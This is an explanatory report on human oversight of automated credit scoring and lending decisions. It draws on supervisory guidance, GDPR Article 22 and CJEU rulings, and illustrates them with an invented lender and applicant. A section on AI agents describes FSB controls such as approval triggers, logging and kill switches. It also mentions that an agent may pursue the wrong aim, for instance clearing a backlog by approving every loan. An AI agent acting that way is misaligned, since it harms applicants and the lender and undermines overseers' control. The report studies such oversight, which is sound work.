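# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop safeguards for automated credit decisions, and the governance risks they introduce

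## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean in a lending decision?

Before making a consumer loan, a lender must estimate how likely the applicant is to repay, then decide whether to lend and on what terms. Loan officers used to do this by reading files. Many lenders now leave most of the work to a statistical model, which turns data about the applicant into a credit score, and to software that approves or refuses the application based on that score. Automation makes lending faster and cheaper, but one mistake in the model or its data can affect thousands of applicants before anyone notices. Financial authorities and lawmakers therefore ask lenders to keep people involved.

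A human is in the loop when a person takes part in an individual decision before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system decides but people control its design, monitor its results and can intervene. If people do neither, the human is out of the loop. In this report, a reviewer examines individual decisions or recommendations and can change them, while an overseer watches the system as a whole and can adjust, pause or stop it. "Supervisor" means only a public authority that oversees banks, insurers or lenders.

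### One application, from form to appeal

Take an invented lender with invented numbers. Real lenders use other scales and may order the steps differently.

Staff make the first choices long before anyone applies. They pick the past loans the model will learn from, define what counts as a failed loan, and choose which facts about applicants the model may use. They also set a cut-off, the lowest score at which the lender approves a loan. Here it is 620 out of 1,000. At that score, the model estimates that six in a hundred borrowers will default, and the lender expects interest from the others to just cover the loss.

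Dana uses her phone to apply for a loan of €8,000. The software collects her form, her payslips and a report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts and repayments. The model gives her 612 points, eight short of the cut-off.

The lender does not trust small score differences near the cut-off, so it has a referral band, which is the range of scores or conditions that sends a case to a reviewer instead of an automatic decision. The band covers scores from 600 to 639 and any application whose payslips contradict the form. Dana's file therefore goes to a reviewer, who finds that the bureau still lists a phone bill she paid last year, and approves the loan.

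The reviewer has made an override, a human decision that departs from the model's result. This is a low-side override because the reviewer approved an applicant who scored below the cut-off. In a high-side override, the reviewer refuses an applicant who met the cut-off, such as one with 631 points, after learning that his employer has just closed.

If Dana had scored 580, the software would have refused her without human review. She would have received a notice explaining the main reasons for the refusal, and she could have appealed. A reviewer might then have found the same paid bill and reversed the decision, but the refusal would already have taken effect, and Dana might have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate in the meantime. A lender that automates every first decision and uses staff only for appeals has nobody in the loop in the sense used here, even though its staff review individual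 cases.

| Step | What a reviewer can do | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nothing in an individual case | Choose the data, model, cut-off and referral band |
| Data collection | Correct an entry or ask for a document | Drop an unreliable data source |
| Score | Nothing during the calculation | Withdraw or retrain the model |
| Cut-off | Act only if the case falls in the band | Move the cut-off or band, or pause automatic decisions |
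| Decision | Accept the model's result or override it | Track overrides and set limits on them |
| Notice | Check the reasons against the file | Correct faulty templates |
| Appeal | Weigh new evidence and reverse the decision | Look for errors that recur across appeals |
| Later results | Nothing, unless a case reopens | Compare approvals, refusals and defaults over time |

This lender uses both arrangements. A person is in the loop for applicants inside the referral band and at most on the loop for everyone else, so the labels describe the path of an application better than they describe a lender.

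*Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), divides the work in a similar way. The EDPS oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and it wrote the checklist for those institutions rather than for banks. In one part, which covers any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect individuals, the EDPS asks, for example, that users get a plain-language account of the reasoning behind each decision under review. In another part, which applies only where operators have authority to intervene, it asks that they be able to pause or halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. These parts don't match the reviewer and overseer roles exactly, because the EDPS also gives these operators power over single decisions. One employee at a small lender may well do both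 jobs, but they remain different jobs, because correcting the decision on Dana's application does not help the next applicant with an outdated phone bill.

### How much of the decision is the person's?

"In the loop" is an imprecise term. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, because most regulators think of it that way. They also call that description problematic, since people affect automated systems in many other ways.

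Even inside a single decision the person's part can be small or large. Siewert, Wetherall and colleagues (2025) sort the possibilities with ideas from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can compute and what it could compute with outside help. Their categories translate readily into lending:

- In trivial monitoring, the machine completes the whole task without needing an answer from the person. The reviewer watches refusals go by.
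- With a single human action at the endpoint, the machine prepares one question and the person's answer settles the matter. The reviewer sees "612, refuse?" and clicks yes or no.
- In an involved interaction, the machine can put several questions to the person and use each answer in what it does next. The reviewer corrects the phone bill, the model recalculates the score, and a discrepancy in income prompts another check.

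A lender could describe all of these as having a human in the loop. The reviewer's knowledge enters the calculation only in the last, although the single click gives the reviewer the final decision. A separate legal test of meaningful human involvement is whether the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result.

Some writers on finance use "in the loop" for human oversight beyond individual decisions. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting humans in the loop by making managers personally responsible for AI, with due diligence, explainability requirements and review committees. A bank could adopt all of these measures without anyone looking at Dana's file.

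### From weapons to loans

The "loop" was originally the military "OODA loop", American planners' description of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, anticipated that machines would complete this cycle in micro- or nanoseconds. Humans would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of in it, monitoring the execution of certain decisions. They could still override the system or change its level of autonomy instantly during a mission.

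Campaigners against autonomous weapons adopted these terms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that use force only on a human command, robots that act under an operator who can override them, and robots that act without any human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US Defense Department called the second kind a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

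Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. Its report cites an account of an American gun system, used against rockets and mortar shells, whose operator had half a second to veto the machine's decision. The same qualification applies to credit. Lending seldom moves that fast, but software can approve a loan and pay it out within minutes, so an overseer who sees only a weekly report cannot stop the payment.

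The terms reached general European AI policy through *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented in April 2019. The group described "on the loop" as the ability to intervene during the system's design and to monitor it in operation, whereas the military idea had not included design.

The second edition of Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued with the country's media regulator in 2020, describes a human "over" or "on" the loop as a monitor who can take over when the model meets unexpected or undesirable events. Its example is a driver who changes a satellite navigation route during the trip because of congestion. With a human in the loop, no decision goes ahead unless a person actively approves it. With the human out of the loop, there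 is no option to override. The PDPC suggests choosing among these by the probability and severity of harm and by whether a person could feasibly take part. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) still lists the framework as voluntary guidance for predictive AI, which includes credit scoring.

### The two meanings of "on the loop"

By the time financial authorities adopted the phrase, it could refer to different activities. Prenio and Yong (2021) surveyed regulators' expectations in *Humans keeping AI in check*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They use "in the loop" for intervention in the AI's decision cycle and "on the loop" for intervention "during the design cycle and subsequent reviews". Someone who validates a credit model in January and re-examines it in July is on the loop by this definition, even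 if nobody monitors the model in between, but not by the PDPC's definition.

Suppose a bureau's data feed breaks, so that the model reads every missing income as zero. A person monitoring the system live may see the approval rate collapse and pause the system within hours. A design committee that meets twice a year might not learn of the fault for months. But the committee can ask whether the model should use income at all, which the person monitoring it may have no authority to do.

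The distinction is less clear in practice. One of the PDPC's examples is Suade Labs, whose software helps financial firms analyse regulation. Suade says it has a human over the loop to tune its model, because some users prefer more false alarms and others more missed cases. This tuning is much like moving a lender's cut-off, and it seems closer to redesigning the system than to taking control while it runs.

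The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recognises oversight at several stages, including before deployment, but treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential because a person can still act before an output takes effect. Real-time oversight in this sense includes both a reviewer examining one file and an overseer monitoring a dashboard.

This report uses both meanings of "on the loop" because both matter for credit. Where the difference matters, it refers to either oversight of design and later reviews, or live monitoring. Few lenders are wholly out of the loop in the design sense, because someone has to choose the model and the cut-off. In the live sense, a lender is out of the loop whenever its system runs with no one in a position to step in.

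### Fairness to one applicant and fairness across many

A reviewer and an overseer also see different kinds of unfairness. If the lender refuses Dana because of a bill she has already paid, she has grounds for complaint regardless of what happens to other applicants. Treating her fairly requires correct data, the same standards that other applicants face, and a way to challenge the result. Prenio and Yong report that the EU's expert group called this last element the "procedural" dimension of fairness.

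The law also prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. An example is a reviewer who demands extra payslips only from applicants of one ethnic group. Comparing two similar files may reveal it.

Other harms can't be seen in any single file. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. If a lender refuses everyone with less than two years in their current job, and more women than men have recently returned to work after raising children, the rule will turn away more women even though sex is not a criterion. A reviewer who checks each file against the policy will find nothing wrong, because every refusal follows it. The PDPC says more generally that some risks to individuals show only at group level, though its example is investors who all follow the same stock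 recommendations.

Overseers often begin with the approval gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. If the invented lender approves 70% of applicants in group A and 56% in group B, the gap is 14 percentage points. Each rate has an automatic part and a human part:

approval rate = share approved automatically + (share referred × share of referrals that reviewers approve)

Suppose the software automatically approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and refers 20% of each group to human reviewers. The reviewers approve half of the referrals from group A and 30% of those from group B. The total approval rates are then 60 + 10 = 70% for A and 50 + 6 = 56% for B. Of the 14-point gap, 10 points come from the automatic decisions and 4 from the reviewers. A reviewer reading one file at a time would not see either number.

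A gap does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income, debts or the size of the loans they want. A lender can also be unfair without producing a gap, by wrongly refusing creditworthy people in both groups at the same rate. Prenio and Yong note that more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness exist. A lender has to decide what it is comparing before it can learn much from a number.

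Lowering the cut-off to 590 for group B alone would narrow the lender's gap but introduce disparate treatment, because two applicants with 595 points would get different answers based on their group. An overseer who finds that the two-year job rule causes much of the gap could instead look for a measure of stable income that predicts repayment equally well and turns away fewer women.

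## What do financial supervisors expect people to do?

Supervisors first wrote rules requiring banks to monitor how staff override credit models. In their later AI guidance, they mostly expect staff to monitor the model. Prenio and Yong drew this contrast in 2021, after comparing documents from nine jurisdictions and several international bodies and interviewing four authorities.

### Overrides in the capital rules

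The older rules concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The Basel Framework, the international standard for bank regulation, lets a bank estimate borrowers' riskiness with its own models if its supervisor gives permission. Under this internal ratings-based approach, the estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold. An employee who moves a borrower to a safer grade usually lowers the capital requirement, so a supervisor has good reason to ask who changed the grade and whether they were right.

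A bank that uses this approach must have written guidance on how staff combine their own judgement with the model's results. People must also review the model's ratings, following procedures that aim to find and limit errors caused by the model's known weaknesses. The bank must identify and monitor overrides so that it can track their performance separately. According to Prenio and Yong, this applies whether staff change the model's output or its input. An employee's adjustment to a borrower's income before the model runs therefore belongs in the same record as a change to the rating afterwards.

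Tracking overrides separately is useful because they are usually a small share of the total. Suppose a bank's reviewers move 1,000 borrowers into safer grades. The model predicted 90 defaults among them, the reviewers' grades imply 50, and 85 occur. The model was nearly right, and the reviewers were far too optimistic. But if the bank looks only at its whole portfolio of 50,000 borrowers, where it expected 2,500 defaults, it could easily mistake the extra 35 for bad luck.

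National authorities write the Basel standards into binding rules, so banks that use the approach must comply. A finance company that uses its credit score only to decide on loans, and not to calculate capital, does not have the same duty.

### Why AI guidance made people necessary

Prenio and Yong found that authorities treat human intervention more as a necessity in their guidance on AI. The authorities want people involved so that model-based decisions do not lead to unfair or unethical results.

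Part of the explanation is that the authorities had begun to consider the effects on customers. International banking standards deal mainly with the soundness of the bank and do not directly cover fairness to its customers. When authorities turned to AI, they judged even a model's reliability by whether its errors could harm consumers or discriminate against them. Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, gave an example from credit scoring: if a lender's past data include few loans to some group, a model may give new applicants from that group poor scores simply because earlier ones rarely got loans. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, pointed out that consumers might not even know that they were facing discrimination. Applicants who don't know won't complain, so someone at the lender has to check for discrimination.

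Accountability also mattered. Traditional models can contain bias and errors too, but Prenio and Yong argue that it is clearer whom to hold responsible for them. With AI, responsibility is less clear below board level. They imagine an algorithm that systematically refuses Black applicants in one postcode, and ask whether the developer, the head of the credit department or the chief executive should answer for it. The speed and scale of AI adoption make responsibility harder to assign, as do models that nobody can readily explain.

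This is a good argument for making someone accountable for the model, but a weaker one for having a person review each decision, since an executive can be accountable for refusals without reading them. Prenio and Yong themselves see some irony in using people to guard against unfairness that AI has learned from people.

The older view still applies alongside the newer one, and a bank may have to satisfy both. Prenio and Yong suggest that supervisors treat models according to their purpose. Conduct supervisors, who look at how firms treat customers, would pay closest attention to models that assess creditworthiness. Prudential supervisors, who look at whether firms are sound, would pay closest attention to models that calculate capital. A single credit model can serve both purposes. When a reviewer upgrades an applicant, the prudential supervisor may suspect that the reviewer was too optimistic,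 while the conduct supervisor may think the reviewer corrected the model's mistake. To answer either supervisor, the bank needs to know what the model calculated, what the reviewer changed and why, and how the loan turned out.

### What the 2024 update added

*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio et al., 2024) updated this survey for the same institute. It reports that, besides "in the loop" and "on the loop", authorities use "human-in-control", which means that people have primacy in making critical decisions. Someone still has to define which decisions are critical, because refusing an €8,000 loan is routine for a lender but may be critical for the applicant.

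The update is more specific about roles and records. An underwriting model has an owner, who is responsible overall for its development and use; developers, who build, test and document it; and users, typically credit officers who rely on its output. The reviewer who approved Dana's loan in the earlier example is a user, and most of an overseer's powers would belong to the owner. Guidance commonly calls for a log of who changed the model, what they did and when. It also calls for other records, including the databases the system consulted, successive versions of its code and the original data behind it.

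Crisanto and colleagues also acknowledge that requiring human intervention could seem to contradict the purpose of a system that accepts loan applications by itself. If the invented lender receives 2,000 applications a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing all of them would occupy about 42 people full-time. Reviewing only the fifth that falls in the referral band would occupy nine.

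Those people need the right skills. Directors and senior managers also have to know enough about AI to challenge decisions based on it, and other staff must be able to check the system independently of those who run it. Crisanto and colleagues add that the authorities will need similar skills.

Very little of this guidance was binding in December 2024. Among the authorities in the survey, only the Qatar Central Bank and several US state insurance regulators had issued regulations specifically on financial institutions' use of AI. The rest had published principles or explained how existing rules apply. Qatar's regulation is unusually concrete about the overseer's authority. It requires a firm to give the overseer of a high-risk system the tools and the power to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

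In early 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 49 jurisdictions, and most respondents had no plans for new regulations on AI in finance. Crisanto and colleagues think this is because existing financial rules already cover the risks and because authorities prefer rules that don't depend on the technology. Even where guidance on AI is non-binding, a supervisor can still object under the general rules on governance and risk management if nobody is watching a lender's credit model.

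### Singapore and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. They deal with individual decisions largely from the customer's side. A financial institution should let people ask about AI-driven decisions that affect them, appeal and request a review. The reviewer should consider relevant extra information from the customer once the firm has verified it. In Dana's case, that information would be the receipt for her phone bill.

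Like any appeal, this review happens after the decision, so it does not put a person in the loop. The principles also apply at the design stage, where a firm should be able to justify using personal attributes as inputs. MAS wants firms to tell customers about their use of AI, though it has warned that too much transparency could confuse people or help them manipulate a model.

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on managing AI risk. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies. MAS expects institutions to strengthen oversight with clear accountabilities and to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, including when the system comes from a third party. Institutions may tailor their approach to their own risk profile. The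 guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027, and institutions can implement them in phases.

The new guidelines place more emphasis than the 2018 principles on the people who oversee the model. A lender that handled appeals well could meet much of what the 2018 principles set out for individual customers, but it would fall short of the new guidelines if nobody was responsible for the model between appeals. Project MindForge, a group of financial institutions and technology companies that MAS convened in 2023, produced a toolkit in March 2026 that gives firms some practical help with managing AI risk.

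The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, also works mainly through principles. In November 2019 it issued one set on AI in general and another on protecting consumers when banks use AI and big data. In 2024 it said that institutions must tell customers about their use of AI, its risks and the use of customers' data, and suggested that they disclose the factors behind AI-driven decisions. This affects reviewers indirectly, because a bank that tells an applicant which factors counted against her needs staff who can find those factors in the file and discuss them if she objects.

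The HKMA has also run a sandbox for generative AI since 2024, a controlled setting in which banks can try out a system before using it on the public. Participating banks get guidance from the supervisor as well as computing power. The supervisor can also comment on a bank's oversight arrangements before any customer depends on them.

### The EU, the UK and the US

Two EU bodies have set out expectations for AI in finance: the European Banking Authority (EBA) for banks and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) for insurers. Based on the capital rules, the EBA has recommended that banks document their statistical analysis of how inputs relate to results when they use machine learning to calculate capital. Developers and overseers do this work before anyone reviews a borrower.

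EIOPA's principles call for stricter governance of systems that can affect people more. For high-impact uses, EIOPA wants insurers to strive for explainable algorithms, even if these perform somewhat worse. Where insurers have no workable alternative to an algorithm that is hard to explain, as in processing images or free text, they can compensate with measures such as more human oversight. This is awkward, because the person overseeing the system has to provide the assurance that an explanation would have given, without having that explanation.

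A reviewer's understanding depends partly on the tools available. In an EBA survey that Crisanto and colleagues cite, 40% of responding institutions used Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs that produced it. Another 28% relied on fuller documentation of the method, 20% on graphical tools, and 8% on sensitivity analysis, which shows how the score moves when an input changes. With Shapley values, a reviewer might see that an unpaid phone bill lowered Dana's score by 30 points and know where to look. But research on credit models has found that some explanation techniques do not reliably capture how a model behaves, so the reviewer may look in the wrong place.

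The EBA's and EIOPA's texts are recommendations and principles. The EU's AI Act is a binding law that classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk and imposes separate duties. In 2024, Crisanto and colleagues thought the two authorities might issue more specific rules to clarify the Act.

The UK has added no AI-specific rules for lenders. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks for soundness, relies on a statement about model risk that took effect in May 2024. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the statement as a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, applies two existing regimes. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable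 for their part of the business. UK rules therefore most clearly identify a senior manager, who may never see an application.

The FCA does not intend to change this as AI becomes more independent. It launched the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services in January 2026, and A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* records that both regimes will stay as they are. But the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

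The review predicts that people will do less of the work themselves by 2030. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* summarises its scale of five human roles, which starts with an operator who uses AI as a tool. A collaborator plans and acts with the AI, and a consultant receives options and a recommendation from it. Further along the scale, people set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee the results. In lending, this means moving from in the loop to on the loop, while the same senior manager remains accountable. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), which followed in October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision and from schemes in which firms test AI.

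In the US, the main text for banks that Crisanto and colleagues discussed in 2024 was the 2011 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Under this guidance, the people who validate a model should check that reports based on its output are accurate, complete and informative, and that they indicate how well the model performs and what its limits are. Reports should also suit decision-makers who did not build the model. If a model's results are uncertain, the bank can bring in human judgement, rely less on the output or use other models alongside it.

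That last suggestion resembles a referral band, though the guidance covered all kinds of models and did not give people a special role in protecting fairness. Credit law separately requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal.

Insurance regulation in some states goes further. In 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers not to use AI in underwriting or pricing unless they can demonstrate that it does not discriminate unfairly or unlawfully. Demonstrating this is a job for an overseer, and the department set out detailed steps for it, with quantitative measures to consider.

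### Oversight of a model from outside

Many lenders do not build the models their staff are supposed to oversee. Crisanto and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,240 respondents from organisations in 87 jurisdictions, across all industries, in which 78% used third-party AI models and 53% used only third-party models. In another survey, of small and mid-sized US financial institutions, 20% had no in-house staff for credit modelling and outsourced it.

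CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if someone else develops, operates or provides it. More generally, supervisors expect a lender to validate a purchased model to the same standard as its own models. They also expect the lender's contract to require the vendor to supply test results, evidence that the model suits the lender's purpose, and information about the model's assumptions and limits.

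A vendor may refuse to reveal a model's code, which is often the vendor's main asset. The lender's staff can then only test the model from outside, for example by changing one input at a time and watching the score, or by comparing its results with another model's. These tests can show that the model penalises short employment, but staff may never learn why. In that case, a reviewer who has to explain a refusal to Dana won't know either.

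### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, issued draft advice for financial institutions on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) offers 12 non-binding practices for institutions to choose from, which the FSB did not intend as an international standard. A small lender with a simple model can adopt fewer of them than a large bank.

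Several of the practices concern people who never see an application. Directors and senior managers would set boundaries for AI, which could include a ban on fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business. If the invented lender's board classed consumer credit as critical and adopted such a ban, the lender could no longer automatically approve or refuse applicants outside its referral band. The FSB also wants staff who did not design a system to monitor it in use, because designers may be slow to find fault with their own work. The lender should record who is responsible at each stage and train people for that stage.

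The tenth practice is about human oversight. The FSB calls oversight meaningful if people have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and contrasts this with box-ticking. Incentive is important because a reviewer who understands a score and has the authority to change it may still leave it alone if her employer measures how many files she closes in an hour. The FSB therefore suggests rewarding the quality of oversight decisions.

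It also recommends that firms track when people override AI, analyse the patterns, and use what they learn to improve the system and the oversight. This combines the two older views, because the firm records overrides, as under the capital rules, and uses the records to find where the model is failing as well as where staff are. The FSB adds that firms should assess whether their overseers are effective.

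For the work itself, a firm can choose among several forms of oversight. The examples in the last column are invented.

| FSB's term | What people do | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | A reviewer signs off all 2,000 applications a day |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps with monitoring | A second model flags a sudden fall in approvals and an overseer investigates |
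| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary, for example when the AI has low confidence | Cases close to the cut-off go to a reviewer |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | The board allows automatic approval only for loans under €10,000 |
| Kill switch | Halt the AI or hand its work back to people in stages | An overseer stops automatic refusals after a data fault |
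| Contestability | Hear appeals and put wrong results right | Dana challenges an automatic refusal |

The FSB defines "on the loop" differently from Prenio and Yong. Its definition includes referral bands, which this report counts as in the loop. A supervisor who hears that a lender has a human on the loop therefore still has to ask which cases that person sees and when.

The FSB suggests choosing a form of human involvement according to a system's importance and risk, while considering cost and technical feasibility. It says full human approval might suit situations where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. It lists its only lending example under contestability instead, where a customer who suspects bias appeals against a refusal.

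### When an AI agent has to ask

These forms of oversight mostly assume that AI produces a score or an answer, which someone can check. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, so a lender may need to control steps that come well before any result. The FSB's June draft makes a number of suggestions for this. If the invented lender used an agent to process Dana's loan, it could apply them in roughly this order:

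1. The lender gives the agent its own identifier and only the access its task needs. The agent can open Dana's application and credit report but no other customer's.
2. Staff define what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do. Here it may ask Dana for a missing payslip, needs approval to pay out more than €5,000, and may never move the cut-off.
3. The agent prepares the payment of €8,000 and stops. One person approves it, or two if the lender requires dual authorisation. The lender may also keep the agent out of the payment system, so that a person has to make the transfer.
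4. The lender records the agent's reasoning at each point where it made a choice, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including what the agent took success to mean.
5. Overseers later study the approvals. If staff approve everything unchanged, they may be rubber-stamping. If they constantly overrule the agent, it may be pursuing the wrong aim. A fall in its accuracy can trigger a switch to closer oversight.

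The person who approves the payment in step 3 sees only the end of the process. If the agent misread Dana's payslip an hour earlier, the payment may still look proper. Reviewers can use the record in step 4 to trace such an error, although the FSB acknowledges that this falls short of a full explanation.

Some banks already keep inventories of their AI agents, listing the tools each one can access and the guardrails around it. In the more advanced ones, according to the FSB, staff review an agent and certify it for use within defined boundaries. Other banks, which have adopted less AI overall, list their AI systems in a spreadsheet.

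The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, strengthened its recommendations on agents. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. Firms still choose the triggers, so a lender that wants few interruptions could set the payment limit at €50,000, and the agent would never seek approval for a consumer loan. A supervisor would have to judge whether that limit reflects the risk.

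The FSB also dropped a suggestion from June that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. For example, a loan officer told to clear the backlog by Friday knows that she may not do it by approving everyone. An overseer should not assume that an agent knows this, and would do better to write the limit down.

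In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed a framework, SAFR, under which AI agents could face more safety checks before carrying out a task. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) gives wealth management and client engagement as examples of where firms use such agents. Lending is not one of the examples, but the agents often review documents and write structured assessments, and a loan application requires both.

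MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

### Risks that the safeguard brings

Supervisors have known for some time that people can cause problems of their own in these arrangements. Prenio and Yong warned in 2021 that having a human in or on the loop could create new governance risks. They drew on a 2020 paper by the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, for the first of these:

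- A person who overrules a correct result from the model could be liable for the error.
- Staff may accept the model's results to avoid having to justify a different view.
- People may introduce bias.
- Subjective overrides may be hard to explain, which makes the system as a whole less transparent.
- Firms have to recruit, train and retrain specialist staff, and directors and senior managers need new skills too, all of which may be difficult.

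## When does the law require a person to be involved?

Supervisors mostly let lenders decide where in the process to involve people. Data protection and credit laws give lenders less choice, but few require a person in the loop, which in this report means involved before a decision takes effect. More often, they give refused applicants the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. In some places, applicants have that right only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the original decision, so lawmakers and courts have had to work out what counts as meaningful involvement.

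### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

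A lender may still leave such a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell her that the decision is automated and give her meaningful information about the logic behind it.

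In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took the view that automation is not "necessary" if the firm could reach its decision by some effective and less intrusive means. They accepted that a very large number of applications might make automation necessary. The invented lender, with 2,000 applications a day, has a fair argument that it meets this test, but a credit union with twenty does not.

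These rules apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose two lenders use the same model and the same cut-off. The first lets the software refuse applicants, so it needs an exception, must explain the logic, and must provide a person when an applicant objects. The second pays a clerk to press "confirm" on each refusal and says that a human made the decision. If that counts as human involvement, the second lender avoids all of these duties, and its applicants are worse off than the first lender's because they get neither a proper review at the start nor a right to one later.

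Under the authorities' guidelines, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. Review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the EU's highest court has cited them.

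The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar view in April 2023 in a case about Uber drivers. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that employees on a risk team had made the decisions. The court held that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. The burden of proof matters for lenders too, so a lender that relies on its reviewers will need records of what they looked at and what they changed.

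### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

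OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in 2018, lost, and went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the "decision", SCHUFA did not owe OQ the explanation required for automated decisions. The lender might owe her one but could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

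In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a company that calculates a credit score is itself taking an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on that score. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, when that decision rests solely on automated processing, and when it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, and nobody disputed that the credit agency SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effects condition was met because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan in almost all cases.

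The CJEU also worried that firms could circumvent Article 22 if a score counted only as a preparatory step. One company could calculate the score and another could sign off on the decision, and Article 22 would not apply to the calculation. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a firm must comply whether or not an applicant objects.

Boardman explained to Bird & Bird's clients in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. An agency needs one of the exceptions for its scores. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a provision of German data protection law might supply one, and had serious doubts about it because the provision covers the use of scores, not their calculation. The legal status of an agency's scores also depends on what its customers do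 with them, so the agency has good reason to ask them to weigh other information.

The judges set no threshold for how "strongly" a lender must rely on a score. The judgment covers a lender that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose scores are too low, but it may not cover one that refuses 70. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, noted that the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores. A lender that uses them differently could therefore get a different answer.

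Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reasonably draws a wider lesson from the result, that it made no difference whether bank staff were involved as long as they followed the score almost every time. But the judges did not examine what the staff did. They found the processing "solely" automated by looking at SCHUFA's calculation, which took place before any bank employee was involved.

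### What the applicant can find out

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot tell what went wrong. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her by automated means and found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested, if anything, that her credit was good.

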